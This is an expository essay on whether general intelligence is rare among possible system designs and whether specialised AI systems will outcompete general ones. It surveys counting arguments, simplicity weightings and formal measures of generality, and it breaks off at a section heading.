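# Specialised and General Intelligence in the Space of Possible Designs

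## The question and the two claims behind it

The space of possible minds, or design space, is the set of all possible designs for a system that processes information and acts, whether or not anyone could build them. It includes animal brains, computer programs that respond to information, and a great many designs that have never existed. Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the idea to ask how rare general intelligence is, meaning the ability to perform or learn a wide range of tasks. A related dispute is whether general systems will lose out in practice to systems built for a single job.

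A chess engine, a honeybee, a human and a current AI model of the kind behind chatbots do not line up on a single scale from simple to intelligent, so describing where each lies among all possible designs takes more than one scale. The engine Stockfish plays chess better than any person but can do nothing else. A honeybee can't learn chess, but it can do many more things than the engine, such as finding its way home, learning which flowers hold nectar and building comb. A human can learn chess, plumbing or medicine, but will lose to Stockfish at chess. The AI model writes programs, translates and answers legal questions, often well. However, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that the ability to learn from experience was still missing, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. A honeybee has some of this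 ability and can learn from experience within an afternoon.

### Design space and its regions

The phrase goes back to "The structure of the space of possible minds", a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Birmingham. Sloman wanted researchers to stop sorting the world into things that have minds and things that don't. Ball (2022), who quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds*, reports that Sloman saw many discontinuities between the two rather than one major boundary. "The space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy," Sloman wrote. He also did not expect a single ranking with humans at the top, since a space with many dimensions has many extremes. Near one of them are thermostats and the speed controllers on engines, which few people would call minds.

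The space contains much more than what exists. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes extraterrestrial intelligence, forms of life that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build.

In a later paper, *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) gave a clearer picture of a discontinuity. He noted that making a system faster moves it smoothly through the space, whereas giving a purely reactive system the ability to deliberate is a jump. In a reactive system, every response fires as soon as its trigger conditions hold, unless another reaction blocks it. Such a system cannot represent several possible actions, compare them and choose one before acting. Sloman presumed that insects work this way, which would put a discontinuity between the honeybee and the human, but he offered this as speculation.

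The same paper pairs design space with "niche space", the space of possible sets of requirements for a design. A design is good or bad only relative to a niche, and usually along several dimensions. Sloman lists speed, running costs, precision and generality, among others. Whether generality is an advantage therefore depends on the environment or the customer.

A region of the design space is the set of designs that share a stated property, such as playing chess or being general. Calling a region small requires a measure, a rule that gives each region a size. The same region can be small under one measure and large under another.

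A narrow (or specialised) system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks and cannot learn far beyond it. A general system performs, or can learn, a wide range of different tasks. A person who knows only plumbing is therefore still a general system, because they can learn other tasks. Games provide the clearest examples of narrow systems. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which is superhuman at Go and competent at nothing else. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces and extends a table by Morris and colleagues that lists the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as "superhuman narrow AI".

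Generality comes in degrees, and there is a lot of room between these and a fully general system. The extended table has a "broad" column in the middle, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the two-way split and proposed five levels. Setting a lower threshold for generality makes the general region larger, so a claim about the region's size means little unless its author states the threshold.

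A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and that people then adapt to many tasks. The term comes from Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. One of their examples was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which could do a passable job on many tasks from a description alone, though nobody had explicitly trained it to do them. They rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that these systems are unfinished and serve as a common base for building task-specific models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes foundation models from narrow models by the breadth of their training data and the range of their later uses, but concedes that both criteria are vague.

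People disagree about where today's foundation models fall. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that the systems of the day were "nowhere near" human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Fortune, 2026). Newer models have appeared since. Even a system well short of human level can be fairly general in the sense defined above.

### Claim A and claim B

**Claim A** is that the space of possible designs is vast and that general intelligence fills a small part of it.

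It is easy to accept that the space of possible designs is vast. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as a subset of computer programs. Every program is a string of binary digits, and the number of possible strings doubles with each digit added. Whether general designs fill only a small part of that space is a separate question, since a region can take up most of a vast space. Writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, popularised the picture of a huge space with humanity in one corner, beginning with Eliezer Yudkowsky's map of minds in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (June 2008). But Yudkowsky drew that map as a warning against saying what all AIs will or won't do. It contains no estimate of how many designs are general, so anyone who cites it for claim A has to supply one.

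**Claim B** is that narrow systems dominate because they do their task better and are easier to build and fund.

Its best-known recent defence grew out of a public quarrel. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and Hassabis replied that he was confusing general with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Two months later LeCun and three co-authors published a full argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reason that a system with finite energy does better on a few tasks if it does not also have to cover many unrelated ones, so they doubt that a model asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. They also argue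 that AI models that cost too much, or are not accurate enough in the domains that matter, will lose out to models that fit those domains better. Kevin Kelly assumes something similar about minds of every sort, writing on his blog The Technium that "trade offs rule". Eric Drexler has described a future in which advanced AI takes the form of many bounded services.

Claim B combines two reasons, and one can hold without the other. A narrow system might be the best available at its task but get no funding because too few people need that task done. A narrow system might also be worse than a general one and still sell because it is cheaper.

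Goldfeder and colleagues recommend aiming for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and they measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They refuse to call such a system general, arguing that no finite system covers every possible task. But it is general by the definition used here, which requires only that a system can learn a wide range of tasks. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "general", and partly about whether one system can keep all those skills at once without losing performance on each.

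The word "dominate" is also ambiguous. It could mean that narrow systems are more numerous, that they hold the best results on most tasks, or that they take most of the money. The recent history of AI poses a problem for claim B on at least some of these readings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, credits specialisation with early progress such as Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, but then describes a clear trend towards general-purpose systems. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that developers adapted almost all leading language-processing models from a handful of foundation models. A defender of claim B can answer that the adapted models are the ones that perform the tasks, and that those models are narrow. That answer depends on whether an adapted model keeps the breadth of its base model, which can be tested.

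Neither claim implies the other. Grammatical sentences are a tiny share of all strings of letters, yet they fill nearly every printed page because writers do not pick strings at random. General systems could be just as rare among designs and still run most of the world's software, if engineers know how to make them and customers want them. Claim A would then be true and claim B false. Even if half of all designs were general, a hospital looking for tumours on scans would buy a narrow system that made fewer mistakes and cost less. If most buyers were in the same position, claim B would be true and claim A false.

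People tend to join the claims by arguing that general designs are rare, so they are hard to find, so they are expensive, so nobody will fund them. Each step needs its own support. An expensive system may well attract funding if one purchase replaces a hundred others. The step from "rare" to "hard to find" goes unnoticed most often, partly because "rare" has more than one meaning in this literature.

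### What "rare" can mean

Sometimes the claim is that all humans are a tiny dot among possible minds, which is a claim about how alike humans are. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* cites the brain parts that all people share, such as the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum. Contributors to the forum LessWrong add the standard emotions and senses that humans owe to adaptation in a common ancestral environment. Anatomy, genetics and psychology can all provide evidence of this likeness. But even if they confirmed it completely, the dot might sit inside an enormous region of general designs that are nothing like people, or there might be almost no other general designs.

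Yampolskiy puts numbers on the dot by comparing the about 100 billion humans ever born with an infinity of possible minds. The arithmetic is correct, but any finite collection gives the same result, including all the chess engines ever written, so the comparison cannot separate general designs from narrow ones.

A different claim is that general systems are a small share of all possible designs. Assessing it requires deciding which designs belong in the space, how general a system must be to count, and which measure to use. The general share may well be lower if the space includes thermostats than if it includes only things that learn. Once those choices are made, the question is mathematical, and the evidence is a proof or a calculation. Existing systems are of little help, because everything evolution and engineers have produced so far is a very small and badly skewed sample. Yampolskiy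 himself describes the minds that engineers have designed as a tiny region of the space, and probably the best explored.

The other claim is that general systems are hard to reach. Reachability is how likely a given process, such as evolution or the training of a neural network, is to arrive at a design. It depends on the process and on where the process starts. Sloman suspected that no treatment of a frog's egg could turn it into a giraffe, but left open whether evolution could get from frogs to giraffes, perhaps by way of a simpler ancestor. Giraffes exist, so some path led to them. Their reachability differs between these cases, even though they make up the same share of the space of possible animals in each.

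In the comments under a LessWrong post by MinibearRex, *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, an anonymous reader asked how likely it was that an AI would ever torture simulated people. An anonymous reply said the odds are "almost entirely unrelated" to the proportion of mind space occupied by machines that would do this. Somebody would have to choose such a machine deliberately, or narrowly miss when aiming for a friendly one. "Almost entirely" is too strong as a general rule. If a search is close to blind, the size of the target region matters a great deal, and it is an empirical question how blind evolution and training are.

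Evidence on reachability comes from the fossil record, living species and training experiments, and from the data and computing power each result took. A training run that produces a general system shows that the training process can produce one with that much data and computing power, but not how many other general designs there are.

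## The space of possible designs and what counting it shows

### Yudkowsky's map and the trillion-bit bound

Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, drew his map of minds for people who asked him what AIs would be like. He thought the question had no single answer, because "AI" covers nearly every possible mind that isn't human. His essay describes nested regions within a sphere. All humans fit into a tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than we are but would still be recognisable to us as people. A wider region holds posthuman minds, which are whatever transhumans might grow into. The rest of the sphere contains minds in general, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman.

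The sphere lies within a larger space of optimisation processes, some of which are not minds. Natural selection is one, and Yudkowsky suggested that AIXI might be another. AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed to do well in any environment a computer could simulate, given unlimited computing power. It is about as general as a design can be, yet it may lie outside the region of minds. A design's place on the map therefore doesn't indicate how general it is.

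Yudkowsky then argued as follows:

1. Consider only the minds whose makeup would fit into a trillion bits or fewer. A trillion bits can take 2^1,000,000,000,000 different values, so there could be about that many minds.
2. "All minds do X" is false if a single one of them doesn't do X, so it has that many chances to be false.
3. "At least one mind does X" is true if a single one of them does X, so it has that many chances to be true.
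4. It is therefore risky to say that all minds do something, or that none do, and fairly safe to say that some mind does.

This is good advice, but the number of chances is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader commenting on the essay offered a claim about all minds that no trillion-bit design can falsify: none of them can work out, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so none of the designs is a counterexample. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky had qualified his claim, and he had indeed written only of "logically consistent" properties. With that qualification, though, the main support for "some mind does X" is that X is consistent, and the number of designs adds little.

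Arbital's material on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, gives a version based on design choices. If a mind involves at least a billion choices between two options, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible minds. This is a lower limit, unlike the upper limit set by Yudkowsky's trillion bits, and it holds only if every combination of choices produces a working mind. Engineers can rarely combine choices so freely. For example, a program that stores its data in one format and reads it in another will not run, even if each format is fine by itself.

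*Counting Arguments and AI*, by the blogger Gyges, reports that a LessWrong page uses a million bits instead. The conclusion is the same with a trillion, a billion or a million bits, so it can't depend much on the number. The conclusion also isn't about how common any property is. Arbital says that we may still think about the properties most minds have, and that if most minds have one we dislike, we may be able to find an unusual mind without it. It doesn't say what most minds are like, or whether most are general.

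People still make the argument in much the same form. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) calls the space of intelligences large and animal intelligence "only a single point (or a little cloud)" within it. This is a claim about how varied minds are, not about what share of the space any kind occupies. Yudkowsky's diagram doesn't show those shares either, because nobody calculated its areas. Gyges points out that posthuman minds take up about half of the diagram, though they would be an extremely small part of all possible minds.

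### Numbering the minds

Yampolskiy notes that if minds are programs, the binary digits of each one also form a whole number, so minds can be listed in numerical order. He proves that the list never ends. He starts with a mind whose favourite number is N, copies it, and changes the copy's favourite number to N+1. Repeating this gives endlessly many different minds. His second proof adds a pause after every step of computation, with one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the second, and so on. The set of minds is therefore infinite but countable, which means that each mind can be given its own whole number.

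Both proofs work equally well for chess engines. The sets of narrow and general systems are both countably infinite, so in the mathematical sense they are the same size. The share of a list that is general doesn't help compare them, because it depends on the list's order. The same systems can be arranged with one general system after every nine narrow ones, which makes a tenth of the list general, or with the two kinds alternating, which makes half of it general.

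Yampolskiy describes a procedure that tests each number in order, keeping those that encode minds and discarding the rest. He recognises that this is difficult because, by Rice's theorem, no general method can tell, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. He proposes a time limit on the test to avoid this problem, but that would discard slow minds, and his second proof produces infinitely many of those. He leaves the distribution of minds across the space to a future field that he would like to call intellectology.

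In a later paper, *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) went further and concluded that most possible minds are more intelligent than human minds. They reasoned that the space contains all possible cognitive algorithms, while humans can perform only a limited number. But a design that runs an algorithm no human could run may still be worse than a human at nearly everything. Most designs are enormous in one sense, which may make the conclusion seem natural. Of all the strings with a trillion bits or fewer, about half have the full trillion, and more than 99.9 per cent are within ten bits of it. But nearly all of these strings are random digits, and a longer string of random digits is no more intelligent than a short one.

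### An example with a fixed core

None of these authors calculates what share of designs is general, so none establishes claim A. Doing so would require a measure and an assumption about what makes a design general. The numbers below are only an illustration, since nobody knows how many bits generality requires.

Suppose that every design is a string of 10^12 (a trillion) bits, and that a design is general if and only if its first 10^6 (a million) bits match one particular core. The remaining 999,999,000,000 bits can be anything. If all strings count equally, the share of general designs is 2^-1,000,000, a decimal with about 301,000 zeros after the point before any other digit. Claim A is true in this example, even though there are 2^999,999,000,000 general designs, a number with about 301 billion digits and far more than anyone could ever list.

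The share depends on whether the core has to grow with the design. If designs grow to ten trillion bits and the core stays the same, the share doesn't change, because the extra bits can take any value. If the core has to take up one bit in every million, it grows to ten million bits and the share drops to 2^-10,000,000.

The count could also allow the core to sit anywhere in the string, as long as the machine finds it and runs it. A trillion-bit string has about a trillion places for it, which raises the share from 2^-1,000,000 to at most about 2^-999,960, still a negligible fraction. But nearly every string much longer than 2^1,000,000 bits contains the core somewhere, so at those lengths almost all designs would be general.

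### Weighting designs by simplicity

Instead of weighting all designs equally, one can give simpler designs more weight. Yampolskiy suggested measuring the complexity of a mind's design by its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. One can then give a design with a description length of n bits a weight of 2^-n, so that each extra bit halves the weight.

Calude, Dinneen and Shu, in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, explain how such weights can act as probabilities. They use self-delimiting programs, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where a program ends. If the machine is fed the results of endless fair coin tosses as ones and zeros, the chance that they begin with a particular n-bit program is 2^-n. Two different programs can't both match the start of the same tosses, so the chances for all programs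 add up to at most 1.

Suppose that the shortest general program is a million bits long. Its weight is 2^-1,000,000, however long we allow programs to be. Since the total weight of all programs never exceeds 1, the share of general designs can't fall below 2^-1,000,000. With equal weights, this program's share would be less than 2^-1,000,000,000,000 once we allowed programs of up to a trillion bits, and it would keep falling as we allowed longer ones. The minimum share under unequal weights equals the share in the fixed-core example because the two set-ups are nearly the same: the machine reads the first million tosses and ignores the rest.

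The lower bound on the share of general designs is still tiny. If every general design has to begin with the same million-bit core, a single thousand-bit thermostat program outweighs all of them combined. Weighting by simplicity stops the share from shrinking towards zero, but general designs are common under this weighting only if some of them have very short descriptions.

Even the coin-tossing interpretation has limits. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^-n, so if every string counted as a program, each length would add 1 to the sum and the total would be infinite. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) argues against treating the sum for self-delimiting programs as the probability that a program picked from all finite programs halts (finishes running). It proves that if you choose a length by any random rule and then toss a coin that many times,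 the probability of getting a halting self-delimiting program is lower than the sum. Anyone who quotes a share for general designs therefore has to say how they would sample designs.

The choice of programming language matters too. Calude and colleagues state the standard result that translating programs from any other language into a suitable universal one makes them longer by at most a fixed number of bits. That is harmless for many purposes, but an extra 100,000 bits cuts a program's weight by a factor of 2^100,000. One could even build a language in which the single digit 1 runs some general design, and every other program is a 0 followed by its ordinary code. This language can express everything the old one could by adding one bit to each old program, and it gives general designs at least half of the total weight.

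Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, describe the same problem for a much simpler property, whether a program halts. They note that it's easy to imagine a universal language in which most programs halt, or most never do, for some trivial reason. Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, read and write on a tape. If the tape has an end on one side, most machines run off it fairly quickly, which can't happen if the tape is endless in both directions. On the toy machine in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, six of the eight three-bit programs halt, but one could equally define a machine on which none do.

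Bienvenu and colleagues also proved that, in the class of languages they study, the share of programs up to n bits long that halt never settles on a value as n grows. This doesn't prove the same about the share of general programs, but it means we can't assume that share settles on a single value.

The weighted total for halting programs has a definite value in each language but is very hard to calculate. Calude and colleagues worked out the first 64 binary digits for one machine, using programs of up to 84 bits and a good deal of proof. A general design almost certainly needs far more than 84 bits, and generality is harder to recognise than halting.

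### What else the count leaves out

Most strings of bits do nothing useful. Gyges compares drawing a mind at random to setting up a very large neural network and never training it, which gives either no output or noise. Narrow competence is also rare. If playing good chess takes a core of 100,000 bits, chess programs make up 2^-100,000 of all strings, which is also too small a share ever to come up by chance. Claim A is therefore informative about generality only if it compares general designs with narrow ones and leaves out the strings that do nothing. If generality takes a million-bit core, chess programs outnumber general designs by a factor of 2^900,000, so claim A still holds by a wide margin despite the objection.

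The illustration assumes that generality takes more bits than chess, which may be false. A learning program can be short because it gets most of its information from data, while a chess program that relies on a huge table of stored positions can be very long. If the two lengths were swapped, general designs would outnumber these chess programs by the same factor. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* gives some support to this possibility by arguing that the most powerful learning processes are simple and general. Its example is the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers developed for language but that can also learn, with almost no changes, to recognise images, process audio and play games.

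The answer then depends on whether one counts the learning program or the trained system. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 2.8 trillion bits, which exceeds Yudkowsky's bound unless they are compressed. The program that trained it is far smaller. On the definition used here, a system that can learn a wide range of tasks is general, so an untrained learner qualifies, provided that it can learn them from the data it would get.

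Different programs can also do the same thing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that any circuit in a brain can be replaced with any algorithm that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. In the fixed-core example, if the machine never reads the other 999,999,000,000 bits, all of those general designs are the same design with different unused bits. Counting behaviours instead of programs can greatly change the share.

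Suppose that out of a million programs, 999,000 do nothing, 990 play chess in 990 different ways, and 10 are general in 10 different ways. Then one program in 100,000 is general. But these programs have only 1,001 different behaviours, because doing nothing counts once. About 1 per cent of those behaviours are general, or about 0.1 per cent if the ten general programs all behave alike. LeCun counts functions, not programs, when he argues that human intelligence is specialised, so his totals are not comparable with Yudkowsky's.

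Another objection concerns how to judge whether two designs are similar. Yudkowsky opened his essay with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Because evolution conserves such parts, he wrote, a person may have more in common with a petunia than one AI design has with another. In the comments, Phil Goetz agreed that the space of minds is very large but rejected this argument for it. He said ATP synthase is a building block, and the same Lego bricks can make very different things. All English documents contain the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than an English novel is like a Russian one.

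Another reader defended Yudkowsky by saying that evolution locks parts in place once other parts depend on them, whereas AI designers don't have this constraint. That explains why living things share parts and why AIs may not, but it doesn't address Goetz's point that shared parts are a poor guide to similarity in general. His point also applies to claim A, since generality depends on what a system can do or learn. Two general systems might share no parts, and a general system might differ from a useless one only in its parameter values.

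Several critics take the vast-space argument to mean that an AI will be a random draw from the space. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* describes it as treating AI designs as "something like random rolls". Gyges compares this with creationist calculations of the odds against a protein forming by chance, which ignore natural selection. The 2008 essay doesn't say that anyone will draw minds at random, and its warning about generalising over all minds doesn't require it. But anyone who argues that general designs are unlikely to appear because they are a small share of all strings does have to assume a roughly random draw.

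*My Objections* compares the powerful minds that people could build in the near future to the thin strands of a very sparse hairball, with vast empty gaps between them. If this picture is right, the volume of the whole design space is a bad guide to how much those minds differ. Weighting each design by the probability that some training process will produce it would put nearly all the weight on the strands. General designs could then have a large share of the weight even if they are a vanishing fraction of all bit strings.

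## What makes a system general

The size of the general region depends on what counts as general, and researchers disagree on this. Under one of the definitions below, a crude learning program that does nearly everything poorly is more general than the chess computer Deep Blue. Under another, a system that solves only trivial problems can be maximally general.

### Success in every computable environment

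*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most inclusive definition. It describes intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns this into a formula. The environment repeatedly sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. A more intelligent agent would also keep count of the results, in case the coins were biased.

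The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action, or into odds for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, such as the coin game. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
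- K(μ) is the environment's description length in bits.
- 2^-K(μ) is the environment's weight, which is larger for simpler environments.
- Υ, a capital upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weights that add up to 1, so some have to count more than others. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that IQ tests rely on the same rule. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a polynomial that fits those four numbers gives 58 next.

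Deep Blue gets a very low score. It earns nearly all the available reward at chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly in the rest. Legg and Hutter compare it with a basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards each action has brought after each observation. Nine times out of ten the learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. The learner scores higher because a small advantage in a simple environment can outweigh near-perfect chess. Suppose chess takes 1,000 bits to specify, and the learner earns 0.01 more than Deep Blue in some 20-bit environment. Chess adds at most 2^-1,000 to Deep Blue's score, while the learner's advantage adds about a hundred-millionth to its own, which is more than 10^290 times as much.

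Whether the basic learner counts as general matters for claim A. Its program is short, so counting it would enlarge the general region under a measure that favours simplicity. But the standard for generality would have to be very low to include it. The learner can't even learn to alternate between two actions, because its table doesn't record what it did last.

The ranking, like the weighting of designs, depends on the programming language. In a language that describes chess in a single digit, Deep Blue scores well above the learner. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between "reasonable" universal machines changes description lengths only slightly, but this requires deciding which machines are reasonable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

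Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because being sure of K(μ) would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing's result shows that no general method can identify all the ones that do. A longer search may find a shorter description, but one can't always be sure that the search is complete. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and offer an approximation that can be used as a practical test. No computer can run AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, so nobody will ever build a system that reaches the top of this scale.

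### Doing a task and learning it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. He thinks performance, which Legg and Hutter use, is the wrong measure because developers can raise it by writing the solution into the system or training it on unlimited examples. His measure accounts for the knowledge the system started with, the practice it had, and how far the test differed from the practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

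In Chollet's formal version, an intelligent system practises a task and produces a "skill program", which then responds to new situations without further input from the system. In this sense, a training algorithm that can produce networks for many games is an intelligent system, while the finished network for one game is only a skill program, however well it plays.

He uses description lengths to measure how far a test differs from practice. He compares the shortest program that handles all the practice situations perfectly with the shortest one that is good enough on the test. The generalisation difficulty is the number of bits needed to produce the test program from the practice program, divided by the length of the test program. If the test program is 1,000 bits long and producing it from the practice program takes 300 bits, the difficulty is 0.3. If the practice program already passes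 the test, the difficulty is close to 0, and passing is no evidence of the ability to adapt.

For Chollet, generality is always relative to a range of tasks, which he calls a scope. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a flat map, but when experimenters asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. People also pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. He concludes that it makes no sense to aim for intelligence over all possible tasks, and that researchers should measure AI against the tasks people can do. On this view, each scope has its own region of general systems in the design space, so anyone making a claim about the size of that region has to say which scope they mean.

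Chollet's test, ARC, consists of abstract puzzles meant to require only innate knowledge of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure skill at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The objection seems right about the test, but Chollet's definition would still hold if other unfamiliar tasks replaced the puzzles.

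Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether they concern what a system can do or what it can learn, and by which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important things humans can do. They quote a 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this definition is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow abilities at the bottom. Goldfeder and colleagues object that matching a human adult doesn't make an AI general, since humans are specialised too.

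A newborn baby can do almost nothing but can learn a great deal, whereas a language model that can no longer update itself may do thousands of tasks without learning anything lasting from them. Legg and Hutter treat this as a difference in how soon an agent earns reward. An agent that already knows what to do earns reward from the start, a quick learner loses a little reward while it learns, and a slow learner loses more. Their formula adds up all the reward, and the total doesn't distinguish a system that knows a lot from one that learns quickly. The definition of a general system used here accepts either ability, so the general region is larger than it would be if a system needed both.

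### Generality apart from capability

Suppose two systems take tests in chess, translation, navigation and medical diagnosis, each with 100 problems. A chess specialist solves 90 of the chess problems and 10 on each of the other tests. An all-rounder solves 30 on every test. Both average 30, so the average doesn't show how they differ. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores lie from their average, does show it, at about 34.6 for the specialist and 0 for the all-rounder.

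In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) define generality as solving the whole range of problems up to some level of difficulty, and argue against defining it as evenness of this kind. A score of 75 in one test may not be comparable to 75 in another, and regrouping the same problems into different tests can change how even the scores are. The main problem is that a low score may only mean that a test was hard. In their example, two agents each solve 62.5 per cent of the same problems. One has fairly even scores but fails every problem in a particular domain, including the easy ones. The other has uneven scores because it solves the easy problems and fails the hard ones. By their definition, the second agent is more general.

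An agent's generality is calculated from a curve showing the share of problems it solves at each difficulty h. The area under that curve is the agent's capability, Ψ. Multiplying the curve's height by h at each point gives a second curve, and the area under that one is M. The agent's spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and its generality is 1/S. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has a spread of 0 and therefore infinite generality.

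The chess specialist and the all-rounder fit this scheme if the problems in every test are evenly distributed in difficulty from 0 to 100 and each system solves the easiest ones first. The specialist solves everything up to difficulty 10, but between 10 and 90 it solves only the chess problems, which are a quarter of the total. Its capability is 10 + 80/4 = 30, and its M is 1,050. Its spread is therefore √(2,100 − 900), or about 34.6, and its generality is about 0.03. The all-rounder also has a capability of 30, but its M is 450, so its spread is √(900 − 900) = 0 and its generality is infinite. The spread equals the standard deviation of the scores in this example because all four tests cover the same range of difficulty.

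The formula can also miss specialisation. If difficulty made no difference to which problems the systems solved, both would solve 30 per cent at every level and have a spread of about 45.8. The formula sets no minimum for capability either, so a system that can solve every problem of difficulty 1 and nothing harder also counts as infinitely general. Anyone who uses this measure to estimate the size of the general region therefore also needs a capability threshold, or the region will include systems that can do only trivial things.

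Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, take up this approach and argue that evaluators should measure generality without assuming any hidden quantity called intelligence. But they calculate the spread differently, by adding up squared distances from the average difficulty of the problems solved, so an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 60 is less general than one that solves everything up to 30. In the original version both are perfectly general, which fits much better with the aim of separating generality from capability.

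Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to people, other animals and machines in 13 comparisons. In one, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were among the most capable, but they were less general than most of the people because they missed easy series with other patterns. Across the 13 comparisons, the correlation between capability and a normalised version of generality ranged from −0.32 to 0.92 and was mostly close to zero or positive. So more capable systems were not usually less general, which is some evidence against claim B. But each comparison covered only one family of tasks, such as mazes or video games, and even a program that only classifies irises can score as highly general among iris problems.

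### Many dimensions and Kelly's corner

All these definitions give a system one or two numbers. Kevin Kelly thinks that any such ranking is a mistake. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, he points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is far behind us in most other ways. Kelly infers that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking that vary separately, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He also says that the space of possible intelligences has "no general purpose state". Human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, so he argues that it sits in a corner of the space, not at the centre with the specialists around it. *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (Kelly, 2015)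 had already described human thinking as a "small corner" of what is possible.

A system can be general by having many abilities, wherever it is in the space of possible minds. The animal examples are evidence against a single ladder of intelligence, but they don't show that nothing is general. The claim that human minds are in a corner of the space leaves open how many different tasks a mind there can learn. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes "a general problem-solving mind, but without any self-awareness". His stronger argument is that a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each job, but this is a claim about trade-offs and needs its own evidence.

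*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes "smarter" meaningless. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is better than the post's author at all of these, and so is clearly the better player. Similarly, a machine could exceed people on every dimension of intelligence, perhaps overtaking them on one after another. A commenter objected that we know which skills make up centre field but have no comparable list for intelligence. Without such a list, it is hard to verify that a machine is ahead on every dimension, but it could still be ahead.

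How often one system beats another on every ability depends on how the abilities are related. If ten abilities varied independently, one of two randomly chosen systems would beat the other on all ten in only about 1 in 512 comparisons. If the abilities rose and fell together, this would happen much more often.

### One factor in the benchmark scores

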